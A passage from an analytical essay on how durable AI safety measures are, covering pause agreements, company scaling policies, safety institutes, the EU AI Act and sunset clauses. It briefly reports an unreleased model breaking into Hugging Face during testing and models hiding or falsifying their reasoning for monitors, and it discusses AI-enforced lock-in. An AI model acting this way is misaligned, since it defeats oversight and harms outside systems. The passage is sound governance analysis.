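| 5 | 310 | 33% | 41% | 66% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 11% | 25% | 65% |
| All | No end | 0 | 12% | 65% |

If each period has a 20% chance of failure, every such arrangement eventually ends, though about 11% outlast ten periods. This is true even though the yearly risk falls as the periods get longer, from about 2.2% over a ten-year period to about 1.1% over a 20-year one. The yearly risk keeps halving, but it doesn't fall fast enough to meet the finite-total condition for lasting indefinitely. So besides being longer, each period has to be more likely to succeed than the one before, and by a good margin. If the chance of failure falls by a tenth each period, the arrangement has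 only a 12% chance of lasting indefinitely.

If the chance of failure halves each period, about 65% of arrangements last indefinitely. Most of the rest fail in the first period, so a government hoping to start such a sequence would gain most by making that period safer.

### A one-month pause

MacAskill applies the idea to AI. As AI progress begins to accelerate sharply, the leading country could pause its most advanced development for one month. Its leaders might then decide they needed another month, and later a few more. They could take the first step alone without losing their lead, and nobody would have to agree in advance to stop for decades. They would make each decision with the latest information and with advice from AI more capable than today's.

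Whether a short pause lasts depends heavily on the length of its extensions. A pause renewed every month would need 59 renewals to last about five years, and each would give opponents a chance to end it. If each renewal had a 95% chance of succeeding, the pause would have only a 5% chance of lasting that long. If each period were twice as long as the last, the pause would need only five renewals, and with the same odds for each, its chance would be 77%. In practice the difference would probably be smaller, because a long extension would probably be harder to win than a short one.

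Past treaties offer some encouragement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews how earlier agreements ended or were extended. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began in 1970 with a 25-year term, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. The United States and Russia renewed New START, which limited their nuclear weapons, for five years in 2021, only days before it was due to run out. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired. The treaty restricting missile defences had an unlimited term, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

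### Why support might not grow

Leaders who want to keep power have a motive that hardly changes. Forethought argues that holding power helps people protect whatever they value, so those who have secured ten years in power have good reason to seek 20 more. Jacob Watts, commenting on MacAskill's post, points out that a pause is different because the motives of the people running it may change along the way. The argument that a pause would keep being extended seems to rest on the assumption that more reflection will persuade people to reflect for longer.

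A short pause on AI development might become a lasting one if leaders spent a month studying the danger and discovered how little they understood. But they could also become bored, lose an election, or conclude from a month without incidents that the danger had been exaggerated.

Support could also fall for a good reason. In an illustrative scenario from Gan, two countries that race face an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. A joint pause of 12 months, with safety research continuing, reduces this to 27%, a pause of 24 months to 7%, and a pause of 36 months to 2.3%. The first year removes 53 percentage points of risk, the second 20, and the third only about 5. These figures depend on chosen inputs and on the assumption that the first country to finish removes the danger from both, so they don't show how long safety research would take. But if the easiest safety problems are solved first,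 each extension would reduce risk by less than the last, while the benefits of AI that people were giving up might keep growing. Ending a pause because the danger had passed would be a success, but support could fade just as quickly while the danger remained.

A short pause could also lose allies if its supporters announce that it might grow. Another commenter, OscarD, notes that people who favour rapid AI progress may see a one-month pause as a slippery slope towards a very long one. Some might accept a month if they trusted it to end, but oppose it if its supporters called it a first step. OscarD doesn't recommend hiding the intention, since that would be dishonest. Hiding it would probably fail anyway, because MacAskill has already published the idea. Open proposals for longer pauses also meet resistance. Semafor reported that Plan A's temporary pause soon drew criticism from people who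 want faster AI development.

A sceptic would find a short pause easier to accept if it ended automatically unless governments voted to renew it, but such a pause would be much less likely to last. Suppose two governments each have an 80% chance of wanting to continue at every review, and decide independently. If both must agree to continue, the pause has a 64% chance of surviving one review and a 26% chance of surviving three. If it continues unless both agree to end it, the chances are 96% and 88%. A government could still withdraw from the second kind of pause, so the actual difference in durability would depend on how much it would lose by withdrawing.

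Finke warns that a known end date has other drawbacks. Developers would use the remaining time to prepare for a burst of development, and lobbyists would concentrate on the renewal decision. Finke still recommends a fixed term of five years with an optional extension of two, because a time limit is easy to verify and has many precedents. Finke would also let a country withdraw with four months' notice, compared with 12 in MIRI's draft. The fastest builders have taken about four months to complete a leading AI data centre, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Short notice makes joining less risky, though it also makes it easier to leave.

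### What each extension would have to build

For a pause to become easier to renew, governments have to use each period to build something the next one needs. A month would be enough to start inspections. On the draft's timetable, inspectors could be at every site with more than 1,000 H100s by day 10, but only if governments had already mapped the sites and trained staff. At the first renewal, leaders would then have some evidence that other countries were complying, instead of only promises.

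The next deadline is when the leader's rivals would catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Periods of one, two and four months add up to seven, so the United States could not complete the third period alone. By then China would need to have joined, and both countries would need working registers and a plan for responding to a violation. In Gan's main example, a two-month delay between detecting a violation and resuming development brings the last workable month forward from 18.9 to 10.9.

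A pause by the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before a company elsewhere caught up. The two countries would have to use that time to bring in others with advanced chips or strong AI developers. The draft agreement offers members access to AI chips that outsiders would not get, and this becomes a stronger reason to join as the agreement covers more of the supply chain. By the end of the second year, inspectors should also have found the smaller clusters and have a working system for checking research. In the earlier table, a pause without research restrictions starts to weaken at about this point.

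For a pause to last, safety research would have to advance in every period. Gan estimates that each percentage point the research takes off the risk of continuing the pause extends the agreement by about two months, provided that both countries do the research and each can check that the other is doing it. Leaders could also point to the results as a benefit of the delay.

Finally, governments would need to decide what conditions would end the pause. Finke found that none of the earlier treaties specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke proposes that a new organisation spend the first five years drafting such conditions for AI, covering rogue systems, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Member countries would have to approve them. Sceptics could then see how the pause might end, and supporters could point to the conditions that remained unmet. But companies might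 look for ways to satisfy the conditions only on paper, and someone who wanted the pause to continue could deliberately cause an AI accident. The organisation would therefore need its own tests and investigators before the first major renewal.

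## Have AI safety institutions and company commitments grown stronger or weaker?

A pause would depend partly on companies keeping their safety commitments and on public bodies that can check them. Most of these commitments and bodies date from 2023 or later, so their survival so far is almost no evidence about how long they will last. If constant, falling and rising failure rates were equally likely at the start, three years of survival would raise the probability of a falling rate only from 33% to 34%.

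Revisions to AI safety institutions and company commitments are more informative because governments and companies usually publish the new text and their reasons. This makes it easier to tell whether a change resulted from the safeguard's own effects or from rivals, elections or new technology.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model became able to give serious help in making a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft before going further. If it couldn't provide that protection, it would pause.

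At first, putting Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy into practice built support for it. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing staff to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have done so. California, New York and the EU then drew on these policies in writing rules for leading developers.

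On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. It kept its existing safeguards but turned the more demanding future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It gave three reasons:

- The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
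- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. RAND had described its top standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

The political shift came from outside the policy, and so did most of the ambiguity, because AI abilities had advanced faster than the science of measuring them. The third problem came from the policy's design. Its requirements rose with the abilities of Anthropic's models, so each new generation increased G in the compliance condition and brought the company closer to a promise it would lose too much by keeping.

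Williams and Freund describe another way the policy weakened itself. Anthropic might have to pause if it declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, so it had a reason not to. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. The company published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. The new policy then removed that threshold, which was the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job, and kept only a much higher one. This shows why a company shouldn't be the only judge of whether its own burdensome promise applies, though it doesn't show that Anthropic misjudged the model.

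In May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed a security requirement as it came due. The company activated stronger security that month but no longer required it to withstand attacks by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the relevant dangers didn't depend much on theft by insiders.

Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with published safety goals, which it grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Williams and Freund were mostly critical of the rewrite at first. They came to think it was better for the company to admit a limit than to retain a promise it wouldn't honour, but they argue that it could have made more unconditional commitments, such as minimum staffing for safety work.

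Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went through four versions in its first 29 months and five more between February and July 2026. The later changes both strengthened and weakened it. In April, Anthropic gave an outside trust the power to request independent reviews of the risk reports. In July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reduced the guaranteed readership of the unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, because some of the information was highly sensitive and the company was growing. Employees are one of the few groups that could defend the policy from inside the company, but only if they know what the risks are.

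### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's policy always had an escape clause. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it applied whenever a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind also warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

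In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause immediately drew criticism.

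The case for such clauses is that one careful company can't make the world safe by stopping alone. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation hasn't yet arisen.

The argument against letting companies relax their safeguards when rivals do is that one company's decision can spread to the rest. Suppose one of five companies releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. The second company will relax its safeguards once one rival has done so, the third once two have, the fourth once three have, and the fifth once four have. The first release therefore leads all the others to relax theirs. If the third company instead waited until three rivals had relaxed, it would keep its safeguards, and so would the fourth and fifth, so one company's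 firmer commitment can help others keep theirs.

The more rivals a company has, the more likely it is that one of them triggers the clause. If each of 11 rivals has a 5% chance per year of releasing a high-risk system without proper safeguards, there is a 43% chance each year that at least one will. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival limits the damage, but it ties the minimum standard to the practices of the least careful company.

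Anthropic's new policy starts with weaker commitments and strengthens them in certain circumstances, whereas the old one kept strong safeguards unless rivals were careless. The company will delay development if necessary to show that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a clear lead. Without one, it will match its competitors' precautions once it has strong evidence that all those with comparable models have contained the risk. If there are four such competitors and each has an independent 80% chance of containing the risk, the chance that all four do is 41%.

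Both promises apply only to models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that have doubled the pace of AI progress. A third promise applies sooner. If a competitor introduces a clearly better precaution at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, which could also help good practices spread, though it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

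Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The escape clauses became broader and more common between 2023 and 2026, but this doesn't show companies copied one another, since they all faced the same competition. OpenAI's largest changes in 2026 had other causes.

### OpenAI's framework and Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model at this level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow work on Astra until those safeguards were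 ready, so in this case a written commitment constrained a leading developer.

OpenAI was also responding to a failure. During testing, another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI hadn't been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

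OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold and began to monitor all reinforcement learning, and all tests involving tools, for its more powerful models. If a monitor raises an alarm and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to stop the activity.

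These checks are stronger than OpenAI's earlier ones, and they came from a failure that people survived, like the new powers nuclear inspectors gained after Iraq. But monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers, so a rival that skipped it could do about 20% more of the same work with the same chips. If rivals don't adopt similar monitoring, OpenAI will have a growing reason to cut it back.

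OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model was at the Critical level. OpenAI had launched it by 11 September (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI's framework allows this if the safeguards are good enough, but the company decides whether they are, and its leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group. OpenAI is also rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer fits the systems the company is building. Both OpenAI and Anthropic decided to revise their commitments around the time those commitments became burdensome, but only OpenAI had already added new requirements when it announced its revision.

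### Signs of restraint in late 2026

After Astra's launch, OpenAI's leaders began to call for limits that would also bind their competitors. In September, chief executive Sam Altman talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. In November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Under his proposal, developers would compare their models partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

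Pressure also came from the companies' own employees. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Researchers described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

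These employees are the kind of constituency that can sustain a safeguard. They understand the danger, the companies need them, and some of their evidence comes from the companies' own safety tests. The testing has made people more worried rather than complacent, but the main cause of the worry is probably the large increase in the models' capabilities rather than the testing. The sources are anonymous and chose to talk to a reporter, so they may not represent most staff. Some of them also fear that executives will put profit before safety.

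Keeping a model inside the company is a limited form of restraint. It stops customers from misusing the model, but Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the model that attacked Hugging Face had never been released. Companies that kept their best models for their own research could also keep advancing while outsiders saw less of the risk.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for settling disputes, publishing results and disclosing conflicts of interest. The assessments are a voluntary pilot programme for now, but OpenAI would find them harder to end if regulators or insurers came to rely on them.

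### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A separate body with power over a company might protect safety commitments better than the company's own policy. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The trust's power to elect directors has no end date but can be amended, according to Fortune's October 2026 account of Anthropic's filing to go public. The co-founders control 50.1% of the vote on almost all other matters through a single share.

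The Trust has gained some influence over safety policy. Since April 2026, it has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports, the reviewers have needed its approval, and Anthropic has had to brief it regularly. But the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the Responsible Scaling Policy and doesn't need its consent. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even though the Trust was in place.

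How long the Trust's power lasts will depend on who can amend it and what they would gain. When Anthropic first described the Trust in 2023, it said a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' agreement. If a future safety decision cost shareholders tens of billions of dollars, they would have a strong motive to do so. The Trust would be self-reinforcing if its decisions won it allies, such as employees who joined because of it or customers who trusted the company more. A serious public dispute between the trustees and investors would test the Trust's power much better than its survival so far has.

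### The British and American institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and both governments renamed them in 2025.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 |
| Mandate after the change | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime and other serious risks, but not bias or free speech | Voluntary standards, national-security tests and assessments of foreign AI |
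| Early resources | Grew out of a taskforce with £100 million | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A much smaller team |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers |

The American and British AI safety institutes changed their names and mandates mostly for external reasons, and neither change followed from the institutes' own results. In the United States, a new president revoked the order that had guided the institute's work, and the new name dropped the word "safety". The British government wanted to emphasise security and economic growth.

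The institutes' expertise probably helped them survive, because companies that benefit from skilled testing have some reason to defend the testers. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described security flaws in their systems that the two institutes had found and helped fix. The British institute has also released Inspect, a free tool for testing models, which researchers elsewhere use.

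Their relationship with developers could also make the institutes more cautious about publishing critical findings. Both began without the legal power to demand access to models, so a developer that disliked their findings could withhold its next one. If an institute worked with five main developers and a harsh report made one withdraw, it would lose a fifth of its access, and perhaps more if others followed. An institute with a legal right of access would lose much less. Opposition to the institutes has been mild partly because they can't block a release.

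### The EU AI Act's moving deadlines

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024 and was to take effect in stages, but parts of it have arrived late. Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring, began in February 2025. Duties for general-purpose models, the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic make, began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026.

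In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the EU AI Act's high-risk rules to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. Parliament and the member governments then agreed to a delay. The proposal did not change the main deadlines for general-purpose models, so the part of the Act most relevant to catastrophe was weakened less than the rest.

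Some of the pressure for delay was external. The US government objected to European technology rules, and European leaders feared falling behind. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The Act's design also contributed, because its requirements depended on detailed technical standards. The bodies writing those standards were late, so companies faced a deadline without knowing exactly what they had to do.

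Postponing a regulatory deadline can make another postponement more likely. Suppose preparing on time costs a company 10, and being unready when the rules take effect costs it 15. If the company is 90% confident that the deadline will hold, waiting has an expected cost of 13.5, so it prepares. If a delay lowers its confidence to 60%, the expected cost of waiting falls to 9, so it waits. As the new deadline approaches, more companies are unready and ask for more time.

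The Act has also given some organizations a reason to defend it. The Commission's AI Office has hired specialists to supervise general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed a code of practice in 2025 that explains how to comply, although Meta refused. The signatories have paid to comply, so they have a reason to want their competitors to pay too. That incentive would be stronger if the Commission visibly punished a company that ignored the rules.

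### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs a group of about 100 experts who review the evidence on what AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. About 30 countries nominate members of an advisory panel. The first full report appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

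The evidence in the panel's yearly report went out of date quickly, so the experts published two shorter updates in late 2025. Each edition also gives the experts practice in working together and gives officials a common set of facts. The idea has spread, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly created its own 40-member scientific panel on AI.

The International AI Safety Report places little burden on anyone, so few people have tried to stop it. It contains no binding rules, gives nobody the power to inspect laboratories and doesn't oblige governments to act on its findings. When governments met in Paris in February 2025, shortly after the first report appeared, the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing declaration. The report may keep appearing for many years without making a stronger agreement more likely. Its survival would be more useful if treaties or laws relied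 on its findings, for example to decide when to change a limit on AI training, but governments and companies would then have more reason to fight over its conclusions.

### When companies' promises become law

Laws can make a company's promise harder to abandon. A 2025 California law requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that breaks its own framework can face a fine, which raises L. But the company can still change the framework if it publishes its reasons, and because the law punishes broken promises, it also gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI and Anthropic now each keep a separate document for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) has a Frontier Governance Framework for this and keeps its Preparedness Framework for internal practices that go further than the law requires. Anthropic's more ambitious voluntary goals are also kept separate,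 so they remain easier to revise.

In August 2025, investors and technology executives responded to rules like these by launching Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The fund supports a single national policy instead of differing state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Meta also created its own political funds.

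This kind of self-erosion has also weakened American clean-energy laws. Leading the Future's initial commitments were about ten times what Congress allowed the US institute for 2024. The money can matter even if it doesn't defeat a candidate, because other legislators may decide that an AI bill isn't worth risking their careers.

Spending in support of AI safeguards has also grown. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports them. Anthropic already meets many of the requirements in laws that mandate safeguards, so it has a commercial interest in seeing those laws apply to everyone, in addition to any concern it may have about safety. A coalition of such companies could help keep a law in place, as makers of CFC substitutes did for the Montreal Protocol.

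Brockman has now supported both kinds of effort. He signed OpenAI's November 2026 call for limits on superintelligence. Wanting a national or international limit is consistent with opposing separate state laws. But if the fund helped block state laws and Congress passed nothing in their place, the limits would remain voluntary, and each company could still revise its own.

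## What if a safeguard entrenches the wrong rules?

Any feedback that makes a good safeguard harder to abandon would do the same for a bad one, since the compliance condition doesn't depend on whether the rule is wise. Firms that sell safety tests will lobby to keep a testing law whether or not the tests are useful. If a chip control becomes harder to remove every year, a government that has found it pointless will have as much trouble removing it as one that wants to cheat.

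Governments would also have to write the first rules when they knew least. The draft pause agreement limits the computing used for training, although Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training would produce a particularly dangerous model. A limit might be far too strict and deny people the benefits of harmless AI for decades. It might also restrict the wrong thing, and people who had come to depend on it might block a better rule. In either case, a safeguard that reinforced itself would do more harm than one that collapsed after five years.

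### Chip controls as a weapon

A government that can switch off dangerous computing can also use that power against rivals or critics. Aarne and Petrie accept that a global system for controlling AI chips could be abused in many ways. In one of their examples, countries with enough votes pass a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one state, perhaps to force that state to share its technology. Within a country, a government that licensed individual chips could refuse licences to users it disliked. A complete register of AI chips would also be very useful to a regime like the one described in *Here Are The Pathways*, a post about lock-in risks. That regime uses AI to seize power and then uses AI surveillance to make organised dissent almost impossible.

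Some controls leave much less room for abuse than others. If a chip can only prove facts about its use, its owner knows what each proof reveals and can refuse to give it. If a chip works only near approved servers, whoever runs the servers can discriminate by location but not between individual users. Licences for individual chips give the issuer the most power. Aarne and Petrie suggest making a licence valid if any one of several major states signs it, so that all of them would have to agree before anyone was cut off. But one careless government could then license a dangerous project.

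### Rules that outlive their makers

Oppressive governments have often ended through events they couldn't control, such as foreign invasion, the deaths of leaders, new technology and rebellion. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that advanced AI could reduce all of these threats. A coup, for example, usually needs soldiers who will turn against the government, and loyal AI systems wouldn't. The paper also cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI systems don't age, so an institution run by them might never need successors. However, the importance of ageing is disputed. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged.

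An AI-enforced treaty could continue after everyone who agreed to it had died and everyone alive wanted to end it. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that stable institutions could themselves threaten humanity's future if their values were badly chosen and too inflexible. An institution determined to keep its values from changing might even keep its AI systems away from arguments that could change those values, and so never consider the best evidence that it was wrong.

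Solving alignment wouldn't remove this danger. A reader of *Here Are The Pathways* pointed out, and its author agreed, that people could align an AI system with the wrong values and so make a bad future permanent.

### An inspectorate with no reason to close

Under the draft pause agreement, a technical body would test new models and use the results to judge whether the limits needed changing. Its staff would probably know more about the danger than anyone else, but many would lose their jobs if the danger passed. Even honest staff could resist closing the body, because they could sincerely believe their work was the reason no catastrophe had happened.

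Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a multi-year record of successful alignment research, established agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment or concentrated power first. These conditions are sensible, but all of them need interpretation, and the technical body would probably do much of it. Even if the body recommended ending the pause, the United States or China could veto the change.

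Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse central control of AI infrastructure, monitoring of training and tracking of researchers. They also want careful review of major changes, in case overzealous officials impose restrictions with little or no benefit. They argue that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. That is a good reason to compare the draft agreement with the likely alternative instead of an ideal world, but it doesn't show that the draft needs every power it creates.

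### The case for making repeal difficult

A safeguard that is easy to repeal may not last long enough for its value to become clear. Even self-reinforcing safeguards are most likely to fail in their early years, and if any new majority could abolish them, many would disappear before the feedback that strengthens them had built up.

Lifting a safeguard too early can also be harder to correct than keeping it too long. A government that keeps a training limit five years longer than necessary can still lift it, but if it lifts the limit a year too early and a catastrophe follows, there may be nobody left to restore it. A government that is unsure whether a danger has passed therefore has good reason to keep the safeguard.

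This argument is strongest when people can still end the safeguard later. It is much weaker for a system that could take that ability away, because a permanent tyranny can't be corrected afterwards either. Even a reversible pause can cause permanent losses, such as the deaths of patients whom doctors might have saved with better AI. But *AGI and Lock-in* points out that some stability may be necessary to stop a later group from locking in bad values.

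### What happens to laws that expire

The simplest protection against outdated rules is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, explains that a temporary law differs from a permanent one only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. This matters because passing any law takes a lot of effort. In the first US Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued for an expiry date on a tax law because otherwise the president or a single chamber could block its repeal. Gersen thinks temporary laws especially suit newly recognised risks, since legislators can expect to know more by the time they vote again.

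*Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) reports that legislatures have renewed temporary emergency laws or made them permanent more often than not. It cites an international study by John Finn, which found that anti-terrorism laws very rarely expire. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, for example, had 16 sections that were due to end in 2005. According to Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?*, the expiring surveillance powers also included one from a 2004 law, and Congress made all but three permanent, then kept those three in force with short extensions.

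The record looks different for other kinds of law. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) studied temporary laws in Israel and found that most had expired. In the United States, Congress let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004, despite proposals to make it permanent.

In the American examples, Congress kept surveillance powers whose burdens were spread across the public, but let a gun law with well-organised opponents expire. If AI safeguards followed the same pattern, expiry dates might remove limits on powerful companies while preserving surveillance of everyone else. A few cases can't establish this, but they are a reason not to assume that expiry removes the worst rules first.

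Having no expiry date can be worse than having one. Congress authorised military force without a time limit in 2001 and 2002, and presidents later used the 2001 authorisation against groups that hadn't existed when it passed. *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) argues that sunset clauses could have prevented or reduced many of the problems with both authorisations.

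An expiry date does little good if nobody examines the evidence before renewal. *Sunset Clauses*, a University of Birmingham blog post, describes a 2016 debate on renewing British powers to restrict terrorism suspects. One member of parliament complained that he had not heard, as he had expected to, how well the powers had worked over the previous five years. The promise of a later review can also make legislators less careful when they first pass a law. Molloy and colleagues recommend building a substantive review into the law, for example by requiring an independent reviewer to report to the legislature before it votes.

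A forced vote can work well when legislators have learned something new. By the time one of the surviving PATRIOT Act powers was about to expire in 2015, the public had discovered that the government was using it to collect telephone records in bulk. The R Street Institute, a think tank, credited the deadline with opening a debate about the policy, and Congress ended the bulk collection that June.

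American states also use expiry dates to control public agencies. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, describe how reviewers recommend closing an agency, changing it or leaving it alone. Jones and Quandt (2025) used state data from 1963 to 2022 and found that these reviews were associated with more consistent gains than other kinds of sunset law. According to the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, success depends on a believable threat of closure and a renewal that legislators actively choose.

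Reviews like these could stop an AI inspectorate from deciding its own future. But the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) measures the success of the Texas system largely in money, reporting $17 saved for every dollar spent. An inspectorate that prevents a rare catastrophe would look wasteful by that measure in every year except the one when the catastrophe would otherwise have happened.

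### How many should have to agree?

Governments can also protect a rule by requiring more than a simple majority to change it. Legal scholars disagree about when this is fair. According to Gersen's survey of the debate, Michael Klarman objects to one generation's majority binding later ones, but not to a majority binding itself. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend a legislature's right to entrench its laws. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport propose, as a compromise, that a law that needs a supermajority to repeal should also need one to pass. For an AI treaty, that would stop a temporary majority from creating restrictions that only a much larger majority could remove.

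The US Constitution sets a high threshold for amendments, normally two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Americans banned alcohol by amendment in 1919 and managed to repeal the ban in 1933. The Constitution also entrenched an injustice until a fixed date. It prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and nobody could amend that clause in the meantime. Congress's ban took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed.

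Suppose five governments regularly review an AI safeguard. Each has a 20% chance of voting to end it while it is still needed, and a 70% chance once it is no longer needed. Their votes are independent.

| Voting rule | Chance of wrongful repeal within ten reviews | Chance an unneeded safeguard survives three reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ends if three governments agree | 45% | 0.4% |
| Ends if four agree | 7% | 11% |
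| Ends only if all five agree | 0.3% | 58% |
| Expires unless three vote to renew | 45% | 0.4% |
| Expires unless four vote to renew | 95% | almost 0 |
| Ends if four agree, with better evidence | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The first and fourth rules give the same results because every government votes at every review. In practice, an expiry date would also end the safeguard if the governments never held a vote.

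Requiring four votes to end the safeguard is a reasonable compromise. It makes wrongful repeal much less likely than a simple majority does, and governments that keep an unneeded safeguard at one review can end it at the next. Requiring all five votes gives each government a veto, so an unneeded safeguard usually survives three reviews. The last row assumes that an independent review halves the chance of a mistaken vote to 10% and raises the chance of a correct vote to end the safeguard to 90%. Better evidence reduces both wrongful repeal and wrongful retention, while changing the threshold mostly reduces one and increases the other.

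Real votes wouldn't be independent. A government that profited from an outdated rule would probably defend it at every review, and because repeal needs four votes, two such governments could block it indefinitely. A frightening incident or a persuasive lobbying campaign could also mislead several governments at once.

Requiring several states to approve new rules makes abuse harder, because one government can't turn the system against its enemies. But as Aarne and Petrie note, if every state has a veto, the one most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be. They also describe a more dangerous case, in which a state secretly defeats the controls on its own chips and then blocks any rule change that would free its rivals from theirs.

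### Fixing the procedure and leaving the rules open

Governments could entrench how they make decisions without entrenching the decisions themselves. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution might resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. An AI agreement could protect regular reviews, independent access to the evidence and each country's right to propose changes, while leaving the training limit and the list of banned research open to revision.

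Under the draft pause agreement, the technical body can adjust definitions and methods, subject to a veto, while changes to the agreement's purposes or governance need a formal amendment. But flexible rules can expand as well as shrink. Scher and colleagues would let the research ban be extended to other approaches to AI that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. An official could use the same flexibility to restrict research that was merely unwelcome.

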